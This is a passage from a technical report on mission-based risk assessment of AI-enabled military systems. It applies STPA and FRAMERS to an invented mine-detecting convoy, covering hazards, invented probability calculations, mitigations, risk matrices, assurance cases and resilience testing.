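A thorough STPA can produce a long list of its own. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, analysed an office tool at the Aerospace Corporation, which advises American space programmes. The tool uses two language models to search managers' weekly reports for risks that affect several customers. The analysis started with four losses and eight hazards and grew to 13 control loops, 155 loss scenarios and more than 100 mitigations. Crombie and Byrne count 69 scenarios that stem from unsafe control actions, but their subtotals for these add up to 83. They do not state how long the work took. A vehicle with a crew, a radio link and an opponent would probably need a larger analysis.

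Defenders of the method reply that analysts should start with few, broad entries. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards for a whole system. Thomas (2023) recommends writing a few general scenarios, looking for solutions, and adding detail only where none appears. For example, if a convoy halts whenever the search stops working, analysts need not list every reason why the search might stop. This approach saves effort early in a design, but it saves less once the vehicle exists, because the contractor can no longer change the design cheaply.

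Software may reduce the work further. In *BluGen*, Llansó, McNeil and colleagues describe security engineering as complex and "manually intensive", which affects its cost and makes results hard to repeat. Their program produces risk plots and a ranked list of mitigations to give engineers a starting point.

A more serious objection than cost is that results are hard to repeat, since two teams may identify different hazards in the same system. Crombie and Byrne list "backdoor malware in open-source NLP models" as a hazard (NLP is natural language processing, the analysis of text by computer). Under the STPA handbook's rules, this is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, because it concerns one component and not the state of the whole system. A team that starts from a particular cause may overlook other routes to the same loss.

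Mutuel says success depends on the complexity of the problem and the choice of team. The team needs an experienced facilitator and people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training who are willing to question their own assumptions. A fixed template also helps. JASA (2025), a Japanese industry association for embedded systems, warns that analysts who look for scenarios just by studying a diagram may take a one-sided view and leave large gaps. Filling in the four kinds of unsafe action for each command is more mechanical, and JASA says this gives the results some objectivity and coverage. But analysts must still choose the losses and draw the diagram themselves. A programme could check how much these choices matter by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists.

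No list of hazards comes with a proof that it is complete. Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds of unsafe control action as "provably complete", and it is hard to think of a fifth. But this covers only the ways a given command can be unsafe, not the contexts, which analysts have to think of themselves, or a controller missing from the diagram. To make the later steps as systematic, Thomas (2025) divides loss scenarios into four formal classes by where in the control loop the behaviour becomes unsafe, so reviewers can check that each class has entries.

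Analysts can use STPA to conclude that a learned model might miss a mine, but even with better record-keeping, the diagram cannot help them predict in which images it will do so. They need coverage measures and stress tests for that. Mutuel accordingly calls such analyses "not a complete solution" for AI. Lists of component faults have the same gap and also leave out losses in which nothing fails, so the gap is a reason to combine STPA with tests rather than return to the older lists.

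### From STPA to FRAMERS

STPA began as a method for preventing accidents. A security version, STPA-Sec, applies the same reasoning to information and to people who interfere with a system on purpose. Military cyber testers then added the mission, using mission-based cyber risk assessments to look for attacks on computers and networks that could stop a unit from doing its task. The US Air Force has its own version. AFOTEC's *USAF Mission-Based Risk Assessment Process for Cyber* describes it as a source of information for requirements, engineering and risk assessments. A related method is the cyber tabletop, a discussion exercise in which some participants plan attacks and others work out the effects on the mission.

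These cyber methods are still in use. The Department of War lists mission-based cyber risk assessment among six recurring activities for planning developmental cyber tests, and the guidebook outline presented by CSIAC (2025) includes an appendix on it. A tabletop exercise on the search vehicle might show how an attacker could delay its mine alerts. But participants who considered only cyber attacks would not ask what happens when the delay coincides with dust.

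Brunton and Saunders present Full-Spectrum Risk Analysis for Mission-based Evaluation of Resiliency and Survivability (FRAMERS), a method that covers all threats together. These include conventional weapons, directed energy, jamming, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Analysts can consider a particular combination of threats without intelligence that an opponent has planned it.

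The Department of Defense's manual on test strategies, *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), requires an MBRA for every strategy and bases the MBRA's steps on STPA. FRAMERS is one way to meet this requirement. The analysis must cover the mission, the climate and terrain, and opposing forces, including threats unique to AI components. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* explains that the rules apply to new programmes and to those that update their test plans. Many fielded systems may therefore have no MBRA. The same document says that DOT&E is introducing tests against combined threats in phases.

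The emphasis on opponents could be a weakness for AI, because dust or a worn camera lens can degrade a system without any attack. FRAMERS has a step for "attack paths", and the Department of Defense wants the finished MBRA to describe attack scenarios. Analysts can correct for this emphasis by returning to STPA's original concern with accidents. Outside defence, Berger's *STPA Guide*, written at the Finnish research centre VTT, works through the method with an autonomous work machine, which is more likely to be affected by mud and poor visibility than by sabotage.

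### The mission, its losses and the documents

FRAMERS has twelve steps in four phases: define the scope, model the system, identify and evaluate measures, and assess and mitigate risks. Six of the steps lead from the mission to a list of hazards. Analysts define the mission and its critical functions, establish the unacceptable losses, collect data, create a functional model of control, identify hazardous states and actions, and map these to the losses. The STPA handbook has a slightly different order, in which analysts name the main hazards before they draw the control model, though in practice they move between the two steps.

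In the invented mine-detection case, twelve trucks must carry water and ammunition along 40 kilometres of unpaved road to an outpost before nightfall. The convoy moves at 18 kilometres an hour, or 5 metres a second. The first truck stays 60 metres behind the stretch of road that the search vehicle's camera is examining. The camera model can find mines on the surface or under freshly disturbed soil. It sends alerts and video to the convoy commander in the first truck.

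Three functions are critical to this mission: searching the road, telling the commander about a mine in time to stop, and keeping the convoy moving. To decide whether something else is critical, analysts ask what the mission would lose without it. For example, the search vehicle's air conditioning is critical if it cools the computer that runs the model, even though the vehicle has no crew.

The mission's owners then decide which losses are unacceptable:

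- L1: death or injury of soldiers or civilians.
- L2: supplies that arrive after nightfall or not at all.
- L3: capture of the search vehicle, and with it the model.

These entries name no component or cause, as Leveson and Thomas advise. The list deliberately omits destruction of the search vehicle, because the owners would rather lose it than a truck. Preventing L1 can conflict with preventing L2, since a convoy that stops for every suspicious object is safer from mines but may not arrive in time. L1 includes civilians because the list should reflect everyone with a stake in the outcome. In an example from Army aviation, Mutuel includes noncombatants, maintenance staff and instructors as well as commanders and crews, but leaves out the opponent.

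Next, the analysts collect documents. The Department of Defense wants an MBRA to draw on descriptions of the mission and its environment, the system's design and known vulnerabilities, intelligence about threats, and the views of users, cyber defenders, maintainers, developers and engineers. In the mine case, the training data record shows gravel and asphalt roads, but the route plan includes 6 kilometres of wet clay. The maintenance manual calls for daily cleaning of the camera lens, but drivers report that mud covers it within two hours. Each document looks reasonable by itself, but the analysts find both problems by comparing them, before anyone runs a test.

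### The control model

The analysts now draw a diagram of who controls what. It shows functions rather than physical connections, so a radio order and a computer signal both count as commands.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Convoy commander | Route and deadline | Position reports |
| Convoy commander | Trucks | Advance, halt | Mine alerts, video, truck positions |
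| Convoy commander | Search vehicle | Search, pause, search again | Mine alerts, video, vehicle position |
| Software on the search vehicle | The vehicle's movement | Speed, steering, stop | The model's detections, wheel speed |

In this diagram, the camera model is a source of feedback. Its detections go to two controllers, the commander and the vehicle's own software. If the model misses a mine, the software does not stop the search vehicle and the commander does not stop the trucks. A design document that lists these controllers as separate safeguards would overstate the protection.

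The diagram also shows that feedback is missing. The commander receives an alert when the model finds a mine and nothing when it does not. Silence may mean that the road is clear, that mud covers the lens, that the computer has stopped or that the radio link has failed. After ten minutes of silence, the commander's mental model is that the road is clear, whichever of the four is true. Every part may meet its specification, and a list of component faults could include all three failures without showing that the commander cannot distinguish them from a clear road.

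An arrow in the diagram means only that a controller can send a command, not that anyone obeys it. The driver of the last truck may not hear the order to halt, or may hear it but need longer to stop on wet clay.

### Hazardous states and commands

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. A mine on the road is therefore not a hazard in this sense, because it belongs to the surroundings and the designers cannot control it. "The model misses a mine" is not one either, because it describes a cause inside one component. The analysts begin with three hazards:

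- H1: the convoy drives on road that the vehicle has not searched effectively.
- H2: the convoy stands still in the open without need.
- H3: the first truck follows too closely to stop before a mine that the vehicle reports.

They define a search as effective if the camera covered the whole stretch and conditions were within the model's operating envelope. Without this definition, H1 would mean little more than that the convoy is in danger. Testers will rarely see a truck hit even a practice mine, but the wording also lets them measure, on every trial, how many metres the convoy drives on road that was not effectively searched.

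The analysts reverse each hazard to get a requirement. For H1, the requirement is that the convoy may drive only on road that the vehicle has searched effectively. It does not specify a method, so engineers can choose a second sensor, a slower speed or a different route.

The analysts then check every command in the control model against the four kinds of unsafe action. The results for the commander's order to halt are as follows.

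| Kind | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The commander orders no halt when dust has taken the model outside its operating envelope | H1 |
| Given | The commander orders a halt in the open although the vehicle has searched the road ahead effectively and found it clear | H2 |
| Too late | The commander orders a halt after the first truck has passed the end of the effectively searched stretch | H1 |
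| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The commander ends the halt before the vehicle has searched a suspect stretch again, or keeps the convoy waiting afterwards | H1 or H2 |

The entries describe the real situation, not what the commander believes about it. "The commander orders no halt because the road seems clear" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, and might lead the analysts to stop looking for others. The analysts do not yet judge whether an entry is realistic. JASA advises leaving that to the scenarios, although analysts may drop a plainly impossible entry if they record the reason. They keep entries for which a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

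The analyst examines the software on the search vehicle in the same way. If dust halves the distance at which the model can find a mine, the software should command the vehicle to slow down. The analyst asks what happens if it does not. The camera may then pass a mine before the model has a usable image of it, which is another route to H1.

### From losses to causes

Finally, the analysts map hazards to losses and check the links in both directions. H1 and H3 can lead to L1, and also to L2 if a wrecked truck blocks the road. H2 leads to L2, and to L1 if the opponent has mortars in range. No hazard leads to L3, the capture of the search vehicle, so one is missing. The analysts add H4: the search vehicle moves beyond the convoy's protection. They might have found it earlier if they had asked what the vehicle does when it loses its radio link.

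For each hazard, they then follow the control loop to look for causes. The fault may lie in the controller's decision, the feedback, the path that carries the command, or the process itself. For H1, the commander may overlook an alert, the model may miss a mine, the order to halt may not reach the trucks, or a truck may slide on clay beyond the searched stretch.

The table below gives a selection for the mine-detection case and names the quality attribute that degrades in each row. A ten-second delay in the radio link illustrates H3. The first truck covers 50 metres in that time, and if it needs another 20 metres to stop, it ends up 10 metres beyond the mine. The analysts have not yet ranked the rows, because they have not judged how likely each cause is or how often it would lead to the loss.

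| Loss | Hazard | Degraded attribute | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: death or injury | H1: badly searched road | Robustness | The model misses mines on wet clay, which its training data did not include |
| L1: death or injury | H1: badly searched road | Reliability | The onboard computer overheats and stops, and the commander takes silence for a clear road |
| L1: death or injury | H1: badly searched road | Security | The opponent paints mines with a pattern that deceives the model |
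| L1: death or injury | H3: truck too close to stop | Robustness | A congested radio link delays alerts by ten seconds |
| L2: late or lost supplies | H2: needless halt | Robustness | Long evening shadows cause repeated false alarms |
| L2: late or lost supplies | H2: needless halt | Resilience | The search software takes 20 minutes to restart after a brief loss of power |
| L3: capture of the vehicle | H4: vehicle beyond protection | Resilience | The vehicle loses its radio link and drives on instead of stopping |

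## From hazard to risk, mitigation and test priority

The convoy's analysts must now rank the seven causes of loss by likelihood and harm, and work out which changes would help most. In the remaining steps of FRAMERS, analysts define scenarios and the attributes to measure, prioritise attack paths, and evaluate the scenarios in wargames or simulations. They then assess the risk to the mission and rank design improvements and tests.

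DOT&E (2010) told test agencies to assess the risk and mission impact of each capability of an information or business system and to set the level of operational testing accordingly. The Department of Defense now expects an MBRA to justify the scope of testing for weapons too, and to recommend remedies, mitigations and tests for each attack scenario.

### From a disturbance to an outcome

Smith and Allensworth build scenarios as event sequences. Each begins with a disturbance, continues with questions about how the system responds, and ends in an outcome such as full success, a degraded mission or the loss of the mission. In their example, an opponent aims a laser at an imaging spacecraft. The first question is whether the solar panels survive the heat, and the analysts take that probability from a fault tree. The second is whether the optical sensor survives if material from the heated spacecraft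 settles on it, which they estimate with physics models. The third is whether a heater can clean the sensor if it fails, and experts provide that probability. The analysts can then compare mitigations, such as a different panel material or a shutter over the sensor. The shutter would protect the sensor but stop it from taking images during the attack.

Each probability in such a sequence depends on what has already happened. This is why the laser, missile and cyber attack in Brunton and Saunders's aircraft example each pose a low risk alone but a high risk together. Brunton and Saunders want analysts to estimate the likelihood of the combination from the individual threats present on the battlefield.

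Their briefing gives no probabilities, so these are invented. On any sortie, the aircraft has a 30 per cent chance of meeting the laser, 20 per cent of meeting the missile and 20 per cent of meeting the cyber attack. All three together destroy it 80 per cent of the time. If the attacks occur independently, they coincide on 1.2 per cent of sorties, and the combination destroys the aircraft on about 1 per cent. If the opponent coordinates them so that the laser and the cyber attack accompany four in five missile attacks, all three coincide on 16 per cent of sorties, and the combination destroys the aircraft on about 13 per cent. Coordination therefore makes the combined risk about 13 times as large, even if each attack is no more common than before.

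### The convoy in clear air and dust

The figures for the convoy are also invented, and differ from those in the earlier fault-tree example. The route has four mines. The camera model finds each one with a probability of 0.95 in clear air and 0.70 in dust, and 30 per cent of missions meet dust. Within each kind of weather, the model's misses are independent. The calculation leaves out the wet clay on the route. The chance of missing no mine is:

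- in clear air, 0.95⁴ = 0.81
- in dust, 0.70⁴ = 0.24
- overall, 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.64

Using only the average detection rate underestimates the probability that a mission misses no mines. The average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70, or 0.875, which gives a probability of 0.875⁴, or 0.59, for four mines. This calculation assumes that the weather varies independently from mine to mine, but all four mines share the weather of the mission, so the misses cluster in dusty missions. Because a mission that misses three mines still counts as only one failure, this clustering leaves more missions with no misses.

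Shared weather made the earlier fault-tree result worse because the model and the commander were backups for each other and dust impaired both. Here it improves the result because the mission needs four successes, which tend to occur together. Ignoring a shared cause can therefore lead analysts to either underestimate or overestimate risk.

The average does give the right number of missed mines, 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 per mission, or one every two missions. To estimate casualties, the analysts also need the chance that a truck triggers a missed mine and the chance that its crew survives.

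### Adding a monitor

Suppose engineers add a runtime monitor that detects dust. It raises an alarm in 90 per cent of dusty missions and a false alarm in 5 per cent of clear ones. After an alarm, soldiers search the route with hand-held detectors. They find each mine with a probability of 0.98, so they find all four in 92 per cent of these searches (0.98⁴). One search in five takes so long that the supplies arrive after nightfall. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 missions.

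| Situation | Missions | No missed mine | No missed mine and on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, no alarm | 665 | 542 | 542 |
| Clear air, false alarm, manual sweep | 35 | 32 | 26 |
| Dust, alarm, manual sweep | 270 | 249 | 199 |
| Dust, no alarm | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | 774 |

The monitor raises the chance of missing no mine from 0.64 to 0.83 and hands over 30.5 per cent of missions to soldiers. Late sweeps reduce the chance of full success to 0.77. The analysts should report both the 0.83 and the 0.77, because delivering late is a different loss from having a truck blown up.

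Of the 170 missions with a missed mine, 123 take place in clear air with no alarm. Smith and Allensworth call such a share of the total risk an importance measure. Here it shows that a better dust monitor would help little, because nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from missions in clear air, when the monitor should not raise an alarm.

### Comparing mitigations

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper by the US Department of Transportation and NASA, divides mitigations into those that make failure less likely and those that make it less serious. Engineers can make failure less likely by simplifying the AI's task or improving the model, and less serious by giving the AI less responsibility or adding redundancy and monitors. The table applies these options to the convoy. Full success means the convoy misses no mines and arrives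 on time. One manual sweep in five is late.

| Mitigation | Invented assumption | Missions with a missed mine | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The camera model searches alone | 36% | 64% |
| Restrict use | The convoy stays at base in dust | 13% | 57% |
| Retrain the model | Detection rises to 85% in dust but falls to 94% in clear air | 30% | 70% |
| Add a different sensor | A radar finds 80% of the mines that the camera model misses | 9% | 91% |
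| Add a similar sensor | A second camera finds 10% of the mines that the first one misses | 33% | 67% |
| Add a monitor | As above | 17% | 77% |
| Train the commander | The commander recognises dust 60% of the time and orders a manual sweep | 24% | 73% |
| Redesign the task | Soldiers sweep every route by hand | 8% | 74% |

Restricting use needs no engineering and greatly reduces the danger from mines, but three missions in ten do not run. It also requires a forecast that is always right, an assumption the table makes. Retraining achieves 70 per cent, and would achieve 73 if the model did not get one percentage point worse in clear air. This small loss lowers the result by three points because clear missions are common and each depends on four detections.

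The two sensor options differ only in how often the sensors miss the same mines. A second camera whose model learned from the same images adds almost nothing. Yu and colleagues call such shared failures common mode errors and give the example of several models that all fail because of poor training. A programme that buys redundant sensors therefore needs to test them on the same mines and count how many both miss, which cannot be calculated from their separate detection rates.

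Sweeping every route by hand leaves the fewest missed mines, but it sends soldiers on foot among the mines, and the table does not count injuries to those soldiers. Stronger armour on the trucks would not change the figures in the table, but it could save lives by making a missed mine less deadly.

Mitigations can also work against each other. If the unit has both the radar and the monitor, the share of missions with a missed mine falls from 9 to 6 per cent, but full success falls from 91 to 89 per cent because more missions wait for a manual sweep. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many late deliveries the mission's owners would accept to avoid one missed mine, and they have to make that judgement because it cannot be calculated.

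Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, recommends recalculating the overall risk for each mitigation option and choosing the one that reduces it most within the budget. Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, a RAND study for the Air Force, consider the effect on missions the most important factor in deciding whether to mitigate or accept a cyber risk. They also judge it impractical to assess every system and mission, so analysts need to prioritise which ones to assess.

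### What to test first

The convoy's analysts do not know any of these probabilities exactly. To find out which uncertainty matters most, they vary one input at a time within a plausible range and recalculate the chance of full success for the design with the monitor. That chance is 77 per cent with the original inputs.

| Unknown | Plausible range | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Manual sweeps that finish late | 0 to 50% | 83 to 69% |
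| Mines the model finds in clear air | 93 to 97% | 73 to 82% |
| Dusty missions the monitor catches | 60 to 98% | 73 to 79% |
| Missions that meet dust | 15 to 50% | 79 to 75% |
| Mines that soldiers find by hand | 95 to 99% | 75 to 78% |
| Mines the model finds in dust | 50 to 85% | 77 to 78% |
| False alarms in clear air | 1 to 15% | 78 to 77% |

The first test should therefore time the manual sweeps, although they involve no AI. Nobody has measured late sweeps, so their range is wide. The range for clear air is narrow because it corresponds to a trial with about 450 mines.

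Bryant suggests ranking inputs by elasticity, which measures how strongly the overall result responds to a change in one of them. In his hypothetical drone example, this ranking favours protecting the ground station from conventional computer attacks. For the convoy, it would put detection in clear air first, since each percentage point of change in that input changes the chance of full success by about 2.3 points, compared with 0.3 for late sweeps. Elasticity helps engineers decide what to improve, but testers deciding what to measure must also consider how uncertain they are about each input.

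How often sweeps are late could also change the choice of design. If fewer than about one sweep in seven (14 per cent) is late, sweeping every route by hand gives a higher chance of full success than the search vehicle with its monitor. If six of 30 timed sweeps were late, the true share would be between about 10 and 37 per cent, a range too wide to show which design is better. With 40 late out of 200, the range would be about 15 to 26 per cent, just enough to favour the vehicle. Most of these trials should take place in dust, where soldiers would do 270 of every 305 sweeps.

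The choice of mitigation also changes which tests are worth running. Without the monitor, the chance of success ranges from 59 to 73 per cent, depending on the model's detection rate in dust, which is uncertain. With the monitor, the range is only about one percentage point wide, because the model then rarely searches alone in dust. A programme that wrote its test plan before choosing the monitor might spend most of its budget measuring a detection rate that barely affects the result. The Department of Defense requires programmes to update the MBRA at each acquisition decision and throughout the system's use, and to check its results against data from live tests and simulations.

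### Three ways to express a likelihood

Testers can measure how long a sweep takes, but they cannot run trials to find out what an opponent intends. Analysts might instead estimate how likely the next mine is to have a painted pattern that deceives the model. They can express this estimate as a level in a risk matrix, a Bayesian probability or an opinion in subjective logic. The table shows the result when one of the last ten mines was painted, and when the unit has not yet recovered any mines.

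| Method | One painted mine in ten | No mines recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix with five levels | Level 1 (below 20%) | Whatever level the analysts choose |
| Bayesian estimate, starting with all rates equally likely | 17%, with a 90% interval from 3 to 36% | 50%, with a 90% interval from 5 to 95% |
| Subjective logic | Belief 0.08, disbelief 0.75, uncertainty 0.17 | Belief 0, disbelief 0, uncertainty 1 |

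#### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of consequence along the other. Analysts place each hazard in a cell and often multiply the two levels to get a score. Comparing these scores with expected loss shows that they can be misleading. Bryant calculates expected mission loss by multiplying the probability of an event by the share of the mission's capability it would destroy, so a 10 per cent chance of losing half the capability is an expected loss of 5 per cent.

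Suppose each level of a five-by-five matrix covers 20 percentage points of probability or loss. A hazard with a 39 per cent chance of destroying 39 per cent of the supplies and another with a 21 per cent chance of destroying 21 per cent both score 2 × 2, or 4, although their expected losses are about 15 and 4 per cent. The scores can also rank the smaller expected loss higher. A 99 per cent chance of losing 19 per cent scores 5 × 1, or 5, while a 21 per cent chance of losing 41 per cent scores 2 × 3, or 6, although its expected loss is less than half as large.

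People also misread risk matrices. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants and found that matrices were not always better than plain text. According to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet about the research, people deciding which of two risks was worse were right in 7 of 18 comparisons with a common type of matrix, and in 11 with the design from the UK's 2020 National Risk Register. The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts might do better, but many officials who read matrices are not trained analysts.

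Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends the matrix as a workshop tool because it directs attention to the highest risks and encourages discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. These points support using a matrix to sort hazards at the start of an MBRA, but not using its scores to choose between a radar and a monitor. A cell also does not show how unsure the analysts are. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, tested an alternative in which healthcare staff marked a range for each risk along both axes.

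#### Bayesian estimates

Smith and Allensworth treat a probability as the analysts' degree of belief, based on everything they know and updated as evidence arrives. Critics can object that when evidence is scarce, the result mostly reflects the starting assumption. In the table, for example, the 50 per cent for an opponent the unit knows nothing about comes entirely from treating all rates as equally likely.

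Defenders reply that analysts can usually break a large unknown into smaller parts for which data exist. Bryant does this for the risk that an insider helps an attacker. From 83 confirmed cases of people who took information out of the US defence workforce between 1985 and 2017, he derives a probability of about one in a million per person. If nine out of ten such people escaped detection, the probability rises to one in 100,000, or 0.2 per cent for a system with 200 operators. The example shows how far simple data can narrow a question, but its result is too reassuring. The one in a million is an annual rate, so over 20 years of service the 0.2 per cent grows to about 4 per cent. Bryant also assumes that the threat is spread evenly across the workforce, whereas an opponent would try to recruit people with access to the system it wants to attack.

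Where no data exist, analysts have to ask experts, who tend to be overconfident. According to Bryant, training can enable about 85 per cent of people to give 90 per cent intervals that contain the true value about 90 per cent of the time. He also cites research in which simple formulas built from experts' answers predicted better than the experts' direct estimates. One of his formulas required a survey of 45 questions, down from an impractical 720 in an earlier version with more factors.

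Numerical estimates are also useful because tests can contradict them. If analysts give each of 20 independent attacks a 10 per cent chance of success, they expect about two to succeed. If seven do, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because that would happen by chance only about 0.2 per cent of the time. An analyst who had rated the chance of success "moderate" could claim to have been right in either case. Bryant acknowledges that his method still needs validation on real, complex systems.

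A harder objection is that opponents react. If they learn that the model misses mines in dust, they will plant mines when dust is forecast, and the figure of 30 per cent for dusty missions will no longer apply. Analysts can respond by calculating a worst case as well as the average. Against an opponent who always waits for dust, the convoy without a monitor has a 24 per cent chance of finding every mine. With the monitor, the chance is 85 per cent in dust and 82 per cent in clear air, so the opponent gains nothing by waiting unless they find a kind of dust that the monitor does not recognise. Similarly, the Department of Defense requires operational tests to represent both the most likely and the most dangerous actions of an opponent. It also allows analysts to work with families of threats when they lack details of a particular weapon.

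Conditions absent from all earlier data cause a similar problem, even without an opponent. Yu and colleagues give this as one reason AI failure rates are hard to calculate. In the convoy's case, the training data contain no wet clay. If one of the four mines lies in clay and the camera model searches alone, the chance of finding all four could be anywhere from zero to 70 per cent. A small trial can narrow that range enough to be useful, which no starting assumption can do. If the model finds 18 of 20 practice mines in clay, the range shrinks to about 49 to 68 per cent. Testing in clay therefore takes priority over testing the timing of sweeps, unless the convoy can take another road.

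For some new conditions, even a small trial is impossible. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using failure data from a comparable system without AI, adding a small probability of an extreme failure, and updating both as results arrive. That probability is a guess, but analysts can still ask how large it would have to be to change their choice of design, and whether anyone can rule out a value that large.

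#### Subjective logic

Subjective logic separates what the evidence supports from what nobody knows. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, and a base rate that analysts assume in the absence of evidence. With r observations for a statement and s against it, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

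probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

For one painted mine in ten and a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.083 + 0.5 × 0.167, or 17 per cent. This is the same as the Bayesian result, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what the extra notation adds. With no observations, the probability is the base rate, which is as arbitrary as a Bayesian starting assumption.

The notation makes a lack of evidence harder to overlook. A commander who hears "50 per cent" cannot tell whether half of 100 recovered mines were painted or the unit has recovered none. The uncertainty is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second. A Bayesian interval contains the same information, but people often drop the interval when they pass on an estimate.

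*iMIA*, a framework for assessing risk to missions that rely on AI, combines subjective logic with hypergame theory, which analyses contests in which the sides may misunderstand each other's options. It is meant to replace overconfident assumptions about opponents. In a mission system that uses vehicles, the method improved four measures by 11 to 20 per cent, including a 20 per cent gain in mean time between failures. These figures measure the system's performance, not the accuracy of the stated uncertainties. Testing that accuracy would require comparing many opinions with what opponents later did.

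### Assurance cases and residual risk

By this stage the convoy's programme has test results, estimates, calculations and restrictions in many separate documents. An assurance case connects them. Kapusta and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. Their top-level claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers divide this into smaller, checkable claims. For the convoy, these claims might include the following.

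| Claim | Evidence so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds 95% of mines in clear air | A trial with about 450 mines on gravel and asphalt | No trial on wet clay |
| The monitor catches 90% of dusty missions | Stored video with simulated dust | No trial in real dust |
| Four manual sweeps in five finish on time | An estimate by the soldiers who do them | No timed sweeps |
| The convoy stays off wet clay | A rule in the operating instructions | No check that another road exists |

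The argument is the calculation that derives a 77 per cent chance of full success from these claims. If a claim proves false, a reader can see which conclusion depended on it. The format also brings together specialists who often work apart. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without considering that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously, while a security team might test its software without examining the model.

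An assurance case can mislead if the people who write it want to field the system, because they may collect only evidence in its favour. Before developers assemble the case, the framework requires them to decide how reviewers will examine and accept it, which makes it harder to lower the standard later. But the developers write those rules themselves, and the framework sets no minimum performance or maximum risk. A separate team should therefore look for evidence against each claim, starting with the gaps in the case.

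Even if every claim in the table holds, the convoy misses at least one mine in 17 per cent of missions. Somebody has to accept this residual risk or pay to reduce it. Kapusta and colleagues require stakeholders to accept the assurance case but let each organisation decide who those stakeholders are. Pentagon safety engineers use risk acceptance matrices like those in the department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, where a more senior official generally has to accept a higher risk. Programmes using such a matrix have to be careful with its levels, because a small change in the estimate can change which official must accept a hazard near the edge of a cell.

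At least two people need to decide whether to accept the convoy's risk. An acquisition official can buy the radar or accept the design without it. The commander, who cannot buy a radar, can postpone the mission or order a manual sweep. Each should sign for a specific risk under specific conditions, such as 17 per cent on gravel and asphalt with the monitor working. If the route changes to wet clay, or engineers retrain the model, neither signature covers the new risk.

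## Testing whether a system detects and recovers from degradation

The convoy's 17 per cent risk of missing a mine assumes that the monitor catches 90 per cent of dusty missions and that soldiers then sweep the road. A stress test can show how much worse the camera model performs in dust, but not whether the monitor raises an alarm, how long the unit takes to respond, or whether the search works again. To learn this, testers have to degrade the system on purpose and time what happens next.

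### The resilience curve

A resilience curve plots performance over time, from before a disturbance until after recovery. Suppose dust reaches the reconnaissance drone at 10:00 and clears at 11:15. The table compares three invented designs that each find 90 per cent of vehicles in clear air. In the design with a monitor, the operator has switched to a radar by 10:15.

| Design | Recall, 10:00 to 10:15 | Recall, 10:15 to 11:15 | Depth of loss | Time to full recovery | Area lost |
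|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40% | 40% | 50 points | 75 minutes | 62.5 point-hours |
| Monitor and radar | 40% | 70% | 50 points | 75 minutes | 32.5 point-hours |
| More robust model | 65% | 65% | 25 points | 75 minutes | 31.3 point-hours |

The area lost is the gap between normal and actual performance, added up over time:

area lost = ∫ (normal performance − performance at time t) dt

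With the monitor and radar, the drone loses 50 points for a quarter of an hour and 20 points for an hour, or 12.5 + 20 = 32.5 point-hours. If 12 vehicles an hour use the road, it misses about four more vehicles than in clear air, compared with seven or eight more without a monitor.

Depth and recovery time are the same with and without the monitor, so only the area shows the monitor's benefit. But the area is nearly the same for the monitored drone and the one with the more robust model. If recall must never fall below 60 per cent, the unit needs the robust model, because the monitored drone spends 15 minutes at 40 per cent. Testers should therefore report all three measures and the minimum recall the mission requires.

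### Eight requirements to test

Pentagon-funded research on measuring recovery began with cyberattacks. *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DTE&A) and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2021) describes a project by the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of universities that works for the Pentagon, to find resilience measures for developmental testers. The project produced FOREST, a method that divides a system's response to adversity into elements and gives each its own measures. These include the timing and accuracy of sensing, the accuracy of fault isolation, and the number of resilient options for each loss scenario (SERC, 2021).

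Researchers at Virginia Tech, led by Emma Meno, then adapted FOREST to AI in a project called FAIREST, which the developmental test office sponsored. FAIREST concerns the period between a drop in an AI-enabled system's performance and a re-engineered solution. Academic research and defence guidance have largely not addressed this period, according to SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026).

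That summary names eight testable requirements. The table applies one reading of each to the drone, with some measures taken from FOREST.

| Requirement | Possible test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation detection | Fly some patrols in dust and others in clear air | Minutes until the alert, share of dusty patrols detected, false alerts in clear air |
| Root cause attribution | Introduce a dirty lens, a faulty update or a weak radio link | Share of causes identified correctly |
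| Response | Let the system react to each fault | Share of faults with a usable option, minutes until it starts |
| Evaluation | Offer a radar search and a slower flight as alternatives | How often the system or operator chooses the one that restores more recall |
| Operator confidence | Ask operators during each patrol how many vehicles the drone is finding | Gap between their estimate and actual recall |
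| Operator readiness | Trigger an alert at an unannounced time | Minutes until the operator has taken over correctly |
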